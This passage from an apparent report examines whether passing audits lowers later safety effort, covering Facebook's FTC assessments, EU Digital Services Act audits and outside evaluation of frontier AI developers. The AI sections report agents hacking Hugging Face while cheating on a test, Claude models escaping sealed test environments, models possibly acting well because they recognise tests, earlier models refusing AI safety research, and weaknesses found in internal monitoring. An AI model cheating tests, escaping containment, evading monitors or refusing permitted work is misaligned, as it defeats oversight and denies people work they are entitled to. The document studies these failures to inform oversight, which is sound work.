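The 2017 assessment came too late to have caused the failure, and the 2015 one could have influenced only the last part of it. The 2013 assessment came before the failure, but it did not introduce the practice that exposed most of the users, which was sharing people's data with their friends' apps. The FTC had already included that practice in its 2011 complaint, and the assessments failed to stop it.

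The FTC (2019) also alleged that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. Enforcement might have weakened after 2013, since policing apps takes continuing effort and managers with a favourable report may see less need for it. There are no published figures on Facebook's staffing or spending for this work that would show whether it did.

### Why PwC's assessments did not catch it

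PwC assessed a statement by Facebook's management about the company's privacy programme against criteria specific to Facebook. If those criteria did not cover Facebook's settings, a firm could do the assessment properly and give a favourable opinion even while the settings misled users. Facebook also chose the assessor, much as Gujarat's plants once did. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that America had been trying to oversee companies "on the cheap".

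Facebook passed PwC's assessment in 2017 but not the next one, two years later. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC could not complete the later assessment, but would have concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were not effective enough. Facebook could have become more careless in between, but PwC had at least as much reason to become stricter, because it was by then under scrutiny from the FTC, which was investigating Facebook, and from privacy groups that had attacked its previous report.

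The 2019 order mainly changed how closely the assessor has to examine Facebook. According to the FTC, the assessor must now gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and must not rely primarily on management's word. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can approve or remove whoever does the work. The FTC kept the interval at two years, although a shorter one would have been the obvious remedy if Facebook had been relaxing between assessments.

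### How the EU grades online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets rules on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor at least once a year, as DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) explains. The auditor grades the company's compliance with each duty as positive, positive with comments or negative, but may decline to reach a conclusion.

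A grade below positive normally comes with recommendations and a timetable, according to Google's account of its own audit. The company then has a month to write an audit implementation report explaining what it will do or why it won't. It must publish this report within three months of receiving the audit report. In its *TIUC DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2024), for example, the social network X reported that it had fixed an error in the forms public authorities use to contact it.

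These audits cover a long period instead of a single day. X's second audit covered 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025, according to X (2025). If a platform stopped answering complaints in the autumn, its auditor could still find the gap in the records the following summer. In principle, this removes much of the incentive to relax just after an audit, at least for work that leaves a record.

### Grades in the first two rounds

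The first Digital Services Act audit reports, on 19 services, came out in late 2024. A year later, 23 services published reports, four of them for the first time, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG's comparison is useful, but the firm has a stake in the subject because it audits some of these platforms.

| Duty | Negative grades, first round | Negative grades, second round |
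|---|---|---|
| All duties together | 11% | 6% |
| Handle reports of illegal content promptly and fairly | 36% | 14% |
| Give users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Tell people what happened to their report | 15% | 43% |
| Tell users the outcome of a complaint | 15% | 24% |
| Give priority to officially trusted reporters | 0% | 23% |

Negative grades became less common overall, which suggests that companies fixed many of the faults, but in some areas negative grades became much more common. These figures are shares of all the platforms graded each year, so they do not directly show whether any individual platform's grade got worse.

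On the duty to tell people what happened to their report, nine of the 21 platforms (43%) received a negative grade in the second round. Four platforms were new that round, so at least five of the nine had also been assessed in the first. In the first round, no more than three services (15% of at most 19) received a negative grade, so at least two platforms must have moved from another grade to a negative one.

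The newcomers therefore cannot explain everything, and neither can a general change of auditors. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, had changed auditor by the second. But the same auditor may test more thoroughly in its second year, once it knows the company. The duty to give priority to trusted reporters may also have become easier to fail because there was more to check, since national authorities only began appointing those reporters in 2024.

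Wikipedia had the sharpest reversal. In the first round it was the only service without a negative grade. Bri, HaeB and colleagues (2024) reported in *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* that its auditor, Holistic AI, had found only a minor fault. In the second round Wikipedia had the highest share of negative grades of any service. It is the closest example in these audits of an organisation that did well and then slipped, and a change of auditor can't be the cause.

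The reversal looks as large as it does partly because of how the grades were counted. Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the act, and KPMG then applied each grade to every duty in the article. One fault could therefore produce several negatives in KPMG's figures. It could also place Wikipedia among the platforms whose grade fell to negative in the calculation above. The auditor's opinion did change, but the cause is unclear. Wikipedia may have become less careful, or the auditor may have tested duties it had barely examined the year before.

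The improvements are just as hard to interpret. KPMG found limited evidence that the repairs to content moderation would last, and reported that platforms had often improved their basic compliance only midway through the audit period. It also concluded that companies' procedures for meeting their duty to assess and reduce broad risks to society had matured. But Liberties, a civil liberties group, compared two rounds of risk reports on threats to elections and found no meaningful change in how platforms described and dealt with those threats. Both may be right, because auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process, while Liberties looked at what that process produced.

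### A bad grade and a new auditor

X's audit record improved even though it had not fixed the problems its auditor found. In the first round, the auditor, FTI Consulting, gave X negative grades for assessing and reducing risks to society. No other service received a negative grade for those duties. FTI found gaps in how X had assessed its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed that a separate assessment of data risks existed but did not produce it.

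X declined to carry out these recommendations, citing the European Commission's open investigation and the risk that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then hired another auditor, BDO. According to Albert, BDO belonged to an industry group that advised withholding conclusions on matters the Commission was investigating, and BDO withheld them. X has no negative grade on any individual duty in KPMG's second-round figures.

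X had not carried out the recommendations, so the missing negative grades are not evidence of better safety effort, although a count of grades would show an improvement. Changing auditors is legal, and other EU rules periodically require it to keep auditors independent. But a company that can replace a critical auditor with a less critical one has less reason to fear the next audit.

By contrast, AliExpress's audit results appear to have worsened. KPMG audited it in the first round and withheld an opinion on the same risk duties. By 2026 its auditor was FTI, which found that AliExpress had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods worked well enough. The harsher result may reflect the change of auditor as much as anything AliExpress did.

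### The third round

The newest reports began to appear in late 2026, and by December some were still missing. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), which covers those available, reports that FTI found the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running, after the company again refused to verify users' ages across the whole site. Because the auditor and the finding were the same in both years, this is a clear example of a fault left unrepaired. Pornhub disagreed with the duty, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy.

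Many auditors again declined to judge matters under investigation. KPMG did so for TikTok on protecting children, transparency and the tools for reporting illegal content. Deloitte left out seven risks at Shein, a Chinese online shop. Several companies had also changed how they scored risks, and Meta had merged its Facebook and Instagram risk reports into one. A platform's record can therefore have gaps in the years that outsiders most want to compare.

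Regulators have meanwhile secured some fixes that the audits did not produce. In November 2026, according to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, the Commission accepted Meta's promise that reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram would take at most two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta has four months to make the change and could face a penalty if it fails.

The European Commission is also using an audit to check changes promised after a penalty. It fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaching transparency duties, and X then promised to improve its advertising archive and give researchers easier access to data. The Commission says an outside auditor will check the changes and X must carry out any recommendations in full. X had no such obligation when it rejected FTI's advice.

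### Faults that appeared after a good grade

Snapchat had no negative grades in the second round. In April 2026, a few months after that round's report came out, researchers from the campaign group AI Forensics tested the archive where Snapchat has to list its ads. According to AI Forensics' *Snapchat's DSA Ad Transparency* (2026), the archive was unavailable 99.7% of the time. After the researchers reported the problem to Snapchat, its engineers dealt with a request rate limit.

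The fault might have arisen after the audit, in which case either nobody at Snapchat noticed that a public archive had stopped working or nobody thought it worth fixing. That would look like slack, but a company that was trying hard could also break the archive by accident. Alternatively, the limit might already have been in place during the audit, and the auditor made too few requests to trigger it. The software's history would show when the limit first appeared. Without that history, the April test cannot show whether Snapchat had become less careful.

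A new feature can also escape the audit. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X asked Grok, its built-in AI chatbot, to undress people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three yearly risk reports had assessed Grok as a risk. She argues that the law required X to include Grok because it was part of the service or a related system. An auditor's favourable grade for the rest of X would have provided little information about Grok.

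AI developers are now coming under the same rules. National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 and gave its developer, OpenAI, until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. These include assessing and reducing risks to society.

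## Frontier AI developers under outside testing and audit

Most outside scrutiny of frontier AI developers is voluntary, though OpenAI's new duties in Europe are an exception. Developers choose who examines them and negotiate what those people may see and publish. They have fixed some of the faults outsiders found, and in 2026 they gave some outsiders more access. None of the reviews and papers described here measures how much effort a developer put into safety after passing a test or audit, so they offer only indirect evidence.

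### Who examines the developers

Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test some models before release. Brundage and colleagues reported that, at the end of 2025, only a few developers took part in outside assessments, and most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user.

Nonprofit organisations do similar work. Apollo Research specialises in models that might deceive their developers. METR tests models, looks for weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring, and reviews the reports in which developers argue that their models pose little risk. According to its *Featured Research*, METR accepts no payment for this work, although companies including Anthropic and OpenAI have given it free access to models.

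In summer 2026, both companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In September they promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside each company with roughly the access an employee has.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

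OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Length or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run, with a second assessment still under discussion |
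| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Misaligned behaviour means conduct that the developer did not intend, such as cheating on a task. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That check would matter most for later effort, since a company can keep the same rules and apply them less carefully.

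An evaluator who stays on site can notice if the developer later tests less thoroughly, while one who leaves after six weeks cannot observe such a change until the next visit.

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord in September that commits them to working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and leaves evaluators without uniform rules.

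Some state legislators want to go further. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly outside audits from 2028, so it cannot yet have produced evidence on later effort. In California, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would require auditors to register with the state. Under SB 813, as introduced the same year, state-approved private bodies would certify developers, who would then gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. Its certificate is the closest of these measures to an ordinary pass. The legal protection could encourage developers to earn the certificate, but it could also reduce their incentive to be careful afterwards unless the certifier kept checking.

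### Four levels of assurance

Because "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of testing to years of supervision, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. A level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how good the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Feasible? |
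|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents and key staff | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Samples of training and testing logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and staff across the company | Expected in early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The full workings of all models, and anything else that causes concern | Not yet |
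| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All systems, hardware and governance, in enough depth to detect active deception | Not yet |

A January 2026 paper called AAL-1 the peak of current practice and counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at this level. METR's new position inside Anthropic gives it access similar to AAL-2, but access alone does not show that METR has done the work that level requires.

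Auditors at the two lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. A developer that deceived its auditors, as the maker of PIP breast implants did, might therefore pass. Auditors at the higher levels would also learn more about a developer's later safety effort, because they would see decisions, staffing and incidents over months or years.

### More findings than passes

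Most outside tests of AI describe what a model can do or how it misbehaves, so few developers receive a certificate that could lead them to relax their safety effort. The developer decides whether to add safeguards, postpone the release or carry on. An evaluator quoted by NPR describes a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before that decision.

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closer, because METR states whether it agrees with the company's conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk of misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but found several supporting arguments weak. For instance, the model might have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests.

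A second review, published in May, was less favourable. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. According to the review, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. A crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so employees who put the chance at 40% and at 1% would have had to give the same answer.

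Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, though one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

Both of METR's reviews broadly agreed with Anthropic but also listed faults. Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks at the first review and for months at the second, so its release did not depend on either. METR counted the absence of major incidents since release as evidence in the model's favour. Among British taxpayers, audits that found an error raised later compliance while clean audits changed little, and METR's reviews had elements of both.

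### Did the fixes last?

OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer and was already on the market. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. The case shows that a developer will act on a specific finding, but not that it became more careful in general.

Earlier Claude models sometimes refused to help with AI safety research, especially in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic reported significantly fewer refusals from Opus 4.6. METR at first objected that nobody had explained the improvement, but withdrew the objection after Anthropic privately described the cause. Anthropic also knew about the refusals from its own use of the models, so it might have reduced them without the institute's tests.

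Other findings led to changes in documents. After pointing out the missing survey answer, METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report. A more accurate report helps readers but doesn't by itself make the model safer. METR also recommended a larger survey, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. Following this advice would take real effort and might reveal risks that the old survey missed.

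METR has also tested developers' defences against their own AI agents. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. In October, an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Someone could study later safety effort by repeating the same attacks after a year to see which still worked, and so whether repairs had lasted through software updates.

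### Time and access from one review to the next

If developers relaxed after favourable reviews, they might give later reviewers less time or show them less. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, when they had previously had several months. That looks like a fall in effort, but competition could explain it just as well as confidence from earlier tests. Testers may also have needed less time once they had built their tools.

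The record for METR and Anthropic points the other way in 2026, though not in a straight line:

| Date of publication or announcement | METR's task at Anthropic | Access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review a pilot report on sabotage by AI | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and staff interviews |
| March 2026 | Review the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions |
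| May 2026 | Review the section on automated research | A non-public supplement, survey questions and further correspondence |
| October 2026 | Work inside the company | About the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |

The first row comes from METR (2025). The May review took about seven weeks. Anthropic supplied the extra document on 6 March, and METR delivered its text on 27 April. Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. By October it had given up that right for METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices.

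For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR also gained access to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI through a joint pilot on the risks from AI agents working inside those companies.

None of this suggests that a favourable review led a developer to cut off outside access. But access measures how much outsiders can see, and a developer's safety effort could fall while access increases. The tasks also differed, so the rows are not directly comparable.

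Even employees who want to help an evaluator may hesitate. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, evaluators could learn less than before even with the same formal access.

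### A safeguard that was off for eleven months

Anthropic uses filters, called classifiers, to block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and tested its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off blocking also switched off the records that might have alerted somebody. If only the discovery date were known, the failure might look like reduced safety effort after passing an audit.

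Anthropic later used another of its models to search the exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts, of which all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap opened five months before METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report, so passing a METR review cannot have caused it. The reviews were also unlikely to find it. METR's two earlier reviews dealt with sabotage by AI, and METR did not examine the chemical and biological sections of the February 2026 report. SecureBio published a pilot review of that report, but Anthropic had left the contractor platforms out of its own assessment, so nothing in the report would have led a reviewer to check them.

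Brundage and colleagues warn of this kind of mistake, in which an auditor is right about a developer's best-known system but misses a riskier one. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company. In this case, an auditor could have asked for a list of every route to the models and tested whether the classifiers ran on each one.

Anthropic has since raised its February risk rating from very low to low. It also concluded that other unknown problems of this kind were more likely than it had thought. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so when The Next Web described the August report.

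### A withdrawn pledge and a summer of incidents

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report four months before Anthropic dropped a pledge, in February 2026, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The timing raises the question of whether outside approval made the company feel free to drop the pledge.

Anthropic had begun loosening its commitments well before that review. In 2023 it had promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, including warning signs, by the time a model required the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without fully defining the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed the approach in October 2024. Since the trend started before the review, something else must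 explain it. Competition is an obvious candidate, because a company that pauses falls further behind when its rivals carry on.

Dropping a pledge is also a poor measure of effort. It reduces future caution only if Anthropic would otherwise have kept its word and paused. In the same month, the company published its first full Risk Report and soon opened part of it to METR, which meant extra safety work. The thresholds in these reports can change, however. The Next Web found that by August Anthropic had rewritten its threshold for novel weapons, from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Because a developer can stay below a threshold by raising it, the number of thresholds crossed is a poor measure of effort too.

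The changes after the summer incidents went in the other direction. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test, and that Claude models escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and entered real organisations' systems. METR investigated the first case and began work on the second. OpenAI and Anthropic then promised embedded evaluators, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low.

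METR's investigation may have contributed to these promises, but so may the incidents, the publicity, the departure of worried researchers and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. All of these happened within a few months. No developer had a similar failure without an outside investigation, so there is no case to compare this one with.

The order of events also does not show that earlier reviews caused the incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, a few weeks after METR published its evaluation of the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model. But METR published ten reviews, tests or investigations involving OpenAI, Anthropic or both between March and November 2026, so almost any incident would have closely followed one of them. The failures also occurred in the developers' test environments, and a model evaluation does not usually establish whether those environments are properly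 sealed.

### The face-analysis re-test

AI has one well-known example of outsiders testing the same products twice. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test later that year and published the results in 2019.

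| System | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that had received bad publicity improved greatly. The two that had not been through the first test still had high error rates, which suggests that the publicity made a difference. However, companies were not randomly assigned to the first test, so the untested firms might have started from a different level. Both tests also used the same photographs, so part of the improvement could reflect work on that particular test.

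These companies had failed in public, so their response does not show how a company behaves after a pass. The re-test also came too soon to show whether the extra effort lasted, and later events made a longer comparison difficult. In 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition and Amazon stopped letting the police use its face-recognition service. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the feature that guessed gender. By then companies faced protests over policing as well as criticism of their accuracy, so those withdrawals cannot be credited to the re-test alone.

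### Conclusions that expire

Frontier models change faster than yearly audits can follow, and the inspection models predict that a long gap between audits then gives a developer little reason to be careful. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, give ChatGPT as an example. In less than a year, OpenAI changed its underlying model and added image handling. Other people built AutoGPT, a program that used such models to carry out multi-step plans, which the original tests had not anticipated. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board to keep revising audit methods because a fixed standard would soon be out of date.

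Brundage and colleagues would also have the auditor list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse automatically if an important one failed. Slow-moving matters such as governance would get periodic deep reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would monitor things that can change daily, such as a system's settings.

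Suppose a developer passes an audit in January on the assumption that a filter screens every request. In March it connects the model to a new service that bypasses the filter. Under a yearly certificate, it could keep citing the January result until the next audit. If the audit's conclusions expire when their assumptions stop being true, the developer loses the pass in March and has to restore the filter or submit to another review. The reward for passing would then depend on what the developer did after the audit.

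Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 listed the claims that had to remain true for its conclusion to cover other models. METR proposed adding the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, because such a developer might have weaker safeguards against sabotage. The May review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not cover the newer, more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

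The method works only if somebody notices when an assumption fails. If an audit had assumed that Anthropic's biological filters ran everywhere, that assumption would have been false from the first day, and the missing records would have hidden this. Developers could also be slow to report a change that would invalidate their pass. Brundage and colleagues' automated checks would reduce that problem if the auditor controlled them, but an auditor using a developer's own dashboard would still have to trust the developer.

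A badly written condition might also discourage useful changes. If every adjustment to a filter required an expensive new review, a developer could delay a repair to keep its certificate. Auditors would need to allow quick fixes and review them soon afterwards.

### Paying auditors to keep looking

Auditors can also reduce their effort. Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han (2024) modelled a market in which a government wants good AI auditing but cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. They used evolutionary game theory, in which companies and auditors gradually copy the strategies with the highest payoffs.

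Paying auditors for catching unsafe companies seems sensible, but Bova and colleagues show how it can undermine itself. Suppose that a thorough audit costs an auditor $10,000 more than a superficial one and that each unsafe company caught earns a $100,000 bonus. If half of all companies are unsafe and a thorough auditor always catches them, the extra work brings in $50,000 on average. Once companies learn to behave safely when they face thorough auditors, perhaps only 5% are unsafe. The extra work then brings in $5,000 and costs $10,000, so auditors stop doing it, and companies can become careless again. (The figures are invented.)

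Bova and colleagues recommend rewarding auditors for investing in better methods whether or not they find anything. Gujarat's accuracy bonus was similar because auditors could earn it at clean plants too. The model predicts that safety will decline across the market when auditing deteriorates, but not that an individual developer will put less effort into safety because it has passed an audit.

Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) expresses the hope that developers who expect an audit and a penalty for failing it will adopt stronger safety norms. It also warns that audits could create false confidence and that developers could tailor their systems to the tests. It argues that regulators need to back auditors' recommendations. Under current voluntary arrangements, a developer that ignores a recommendation usually risks little more than criticism.

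### Spending a safety gain on capability

Even if an audit makes a developer's system safer, it could increase danger overall, because the developer may respond to better safeguards by building a more capable and riskier model. Economists call this risk compensation. The classic example is Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously.

A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. A developer chooses a level of capability, C. Earlier safety work has reached a level S, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S). More capability lowers that chance, and more safety work raises it. If there is no catastrophe, the developer's payoff is C + k, where k is the value it places on a world without advanced AI, compared with a catastrophe. It therefore maximises

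e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

The developer's best choice of capability is C = S − k, where S is the level of safety, or no advanced AI if S is below k. With k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 leads the developer to raise C from 1 to 3. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe then falls from 61% to 47%, even though the safety work succeeded. The developer accepts the extra risk because it gains so much from the extra capability.

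The result depends on capability remaining just as valuable however far it goes. If nothing above C = 3 is worth having, further safety work eventually helps:

| Safety level (S) | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
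| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Aviation seems to have followed the second pattern. Aircraft first had to become safe enough for people to use them widely, and that wide use led to more crashes than if nobody had flown. Later safety work made each flight much less dangerous, and there was a limit to what airlines could gain by flying recklessly.

Another objection to applying the model to AI is that developers and safety researchers may not want very different things, and may mainly disagree about how large the risks are. If so, evidence from an audit might narrow their disagreement. A developer racing a rival may also already be building capability as fast as it can, which would leave it little room to speed up in response to a safety gain. Training models on human feedback made them more reliable and may have encouraged developers to release more capable ones, but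 this does not show how much of the safety gain developers gave up.

In the model, a mistaken audit can make a catastrophe more likely. If safety is really at level 2 but a lenient audit convinces the developer that it is at 4, the developer chooses C = 3, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls to 22%, compared with 61% if the developer had known the true level. An audit that exposed the weakness would raise the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. A pass that only confirms what the developer already believed has no effect in this model.

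Risk compensation also differs from reducing safety effort after passing an audit. The developer may put as much effort into safety as before, or more, and still run a greater risk because it has built a more dangerous system. Records of safety staff and testing hours would not show the added risk, and a rise in incidents could be mistaken for a drop in the safety team's effort.

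## Voters, customers and regulators as judges of an audited party

How much a pass is worth to an organisation depends on who acts on the result. In Brazil, the same municipal audits that helped voters remove corrupt mayors had little visible effect on the senior officials who worked under them. Ferrali and Kim followed about 275,000 of these officials, who never face an election. Audits hardly changed how many of them left or lost their jobs, even where the auditors had found strong evidence of corruption. Brazilian law allows dismissal or prison in such cases, but the comptroller's office cannot punish anyone itself and has to rely on others to act on its reports. (The officials may still have behaved better for fear of an audit. Ferrali and Kim could not tell whether dismissals were rare because punishment was weak or because few officials were corrupt.)

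Voters, customers and regulators can all act on an audit, but in different ways:

| | Voters | Customers | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| When they judge | On fixed dates, years apart | At any time | At inspections, on dates they choose or the law sets |
| What they see | Published reports and the services they use | Their own experience, the news, and any grade or certificate | Whatever their inspectors examine, including private records |
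| What they can do | Keep the mayor or replace him | Leave, buy less or pay less, each for themselves | Fine, order repairs, come back sooner or close the business |
| What they compare with | A challenger, often untried | Rival suppliers, or doing without | A written rule |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the voters | Sometimes the customers, sometimes outsiders | Mostly other people |
| Likely effect of a pass on later effort | Down, if challengers look worse | Little change or up if poor quality would soon show, down if it would not | Down if the regulator then stays away, little change if it keeps checking |

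The prediction for voters comes from the model behind the Puerto Rican study, in which a proven mayor only has to match what voters expect from an untried challenger to win re-election. The mayor can also relax because he keeps the same job even if his support falls from 60% to 52%. But a company that loses 8% of its customers loses about 8% of its revenue, even if most of its customers remain satisfied.

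### Customers who can leave at any time

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) models a firm under pressure from its customers, who learn from the news its product generates and pay more when they think better of the product. Varas and colleagues later built their inspection model on this one, so quality, shocks and reputation work in much the same way in both, but the 2013 model has no inspector.

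The working version, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2010), shows that the effect of a good reputation depends on the kind of news customers receive. If they hear only of breakthroughs, which a low-quality product never produces, a breakthrough makes them certain that quality is high and raises the firm's reputation to 1. A firm with a reputation of 0.3 would gain 0.7 from a breakthrough, while a firm at 0.9 would gain only 0.1, so the better-regarded firm has less reason to make an effort. The firm stops making an effort after a breakthrough and resumes once its reputation has fallen far enough. An auditor that announced passes but not failures could create a similar cycle.

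The incentive is reversed if customers hear only of breakdowns, such as exploding batteries, which a high-quality product never suffers. A breakdown destroys the firm's reputation, so a firm with a reputation of 0.9 has three times as much to lose as one at 0.3. The trusted firm therefore keeps working, while the distrusted one may give up. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a study that fits this pattern, in which eBay sellers who received negative feedback became more likely to receive more of it and to leave the site.

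Fear of a breakdown works only if poor quality comes to light soon enough. In the model, a fully trusted firm can be relied on to keep working if

λμ(1 − c) / [r(r + λ + μ)] > c.

Here μ is the number of public breakdowns a year that a low-quality product would suffer on average, and c is the yearly cost of full effort as a share of a fully trusted firm's revenue. As in the inspection example, λ is the number of shocks a year and r is the discount rate. With r = 0.1 and λ = 1, the condition sets these limits:

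| Average time before poor quality shows | Highest cost of effort the firm will bear |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 76% of revenue |
| 20 years | 30% of revenue |
| 100 years | 8% of revenue |

If effort costs half of revenue, as in the inspection example, poor quality has to show within about eight years on average for the firm to keep up its effort. The limit is this long because the model assumes that customers who have seen a breakdown never trust the firm again. If they forgave it after a year, the firm would have less to lose, and poor quality would have to show much sooner.

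Most news is less conclusive than a breakthrough or a breakdown. Customers read mixed reviews, and one more review hardly changes the mind of somebody who is already almost certain. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn find that a firm with a nearly perfect reputation then relaxes. In one of their numerical examples, effort costs 1% of a fully trusted firm's revenue, and the firm works until customers are 90% sure of its quality. In another, effort costs 6%, and the firm works only while customers are between 91% and 96% sure. Within that narrow range it has the most to lose, because a few bad reviews could leave it with a reputation from which it might never recover. (The firm in both examples is very impatient, so the exact percentages mean little.)

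A pass from a respected auditor could reduce the developer's safety effort by making customers so confident that they ignore ordinary signs of trouble. It could also increase that effort by giving the developer a good reputation that an accident would destroy.

### When customers stop learning

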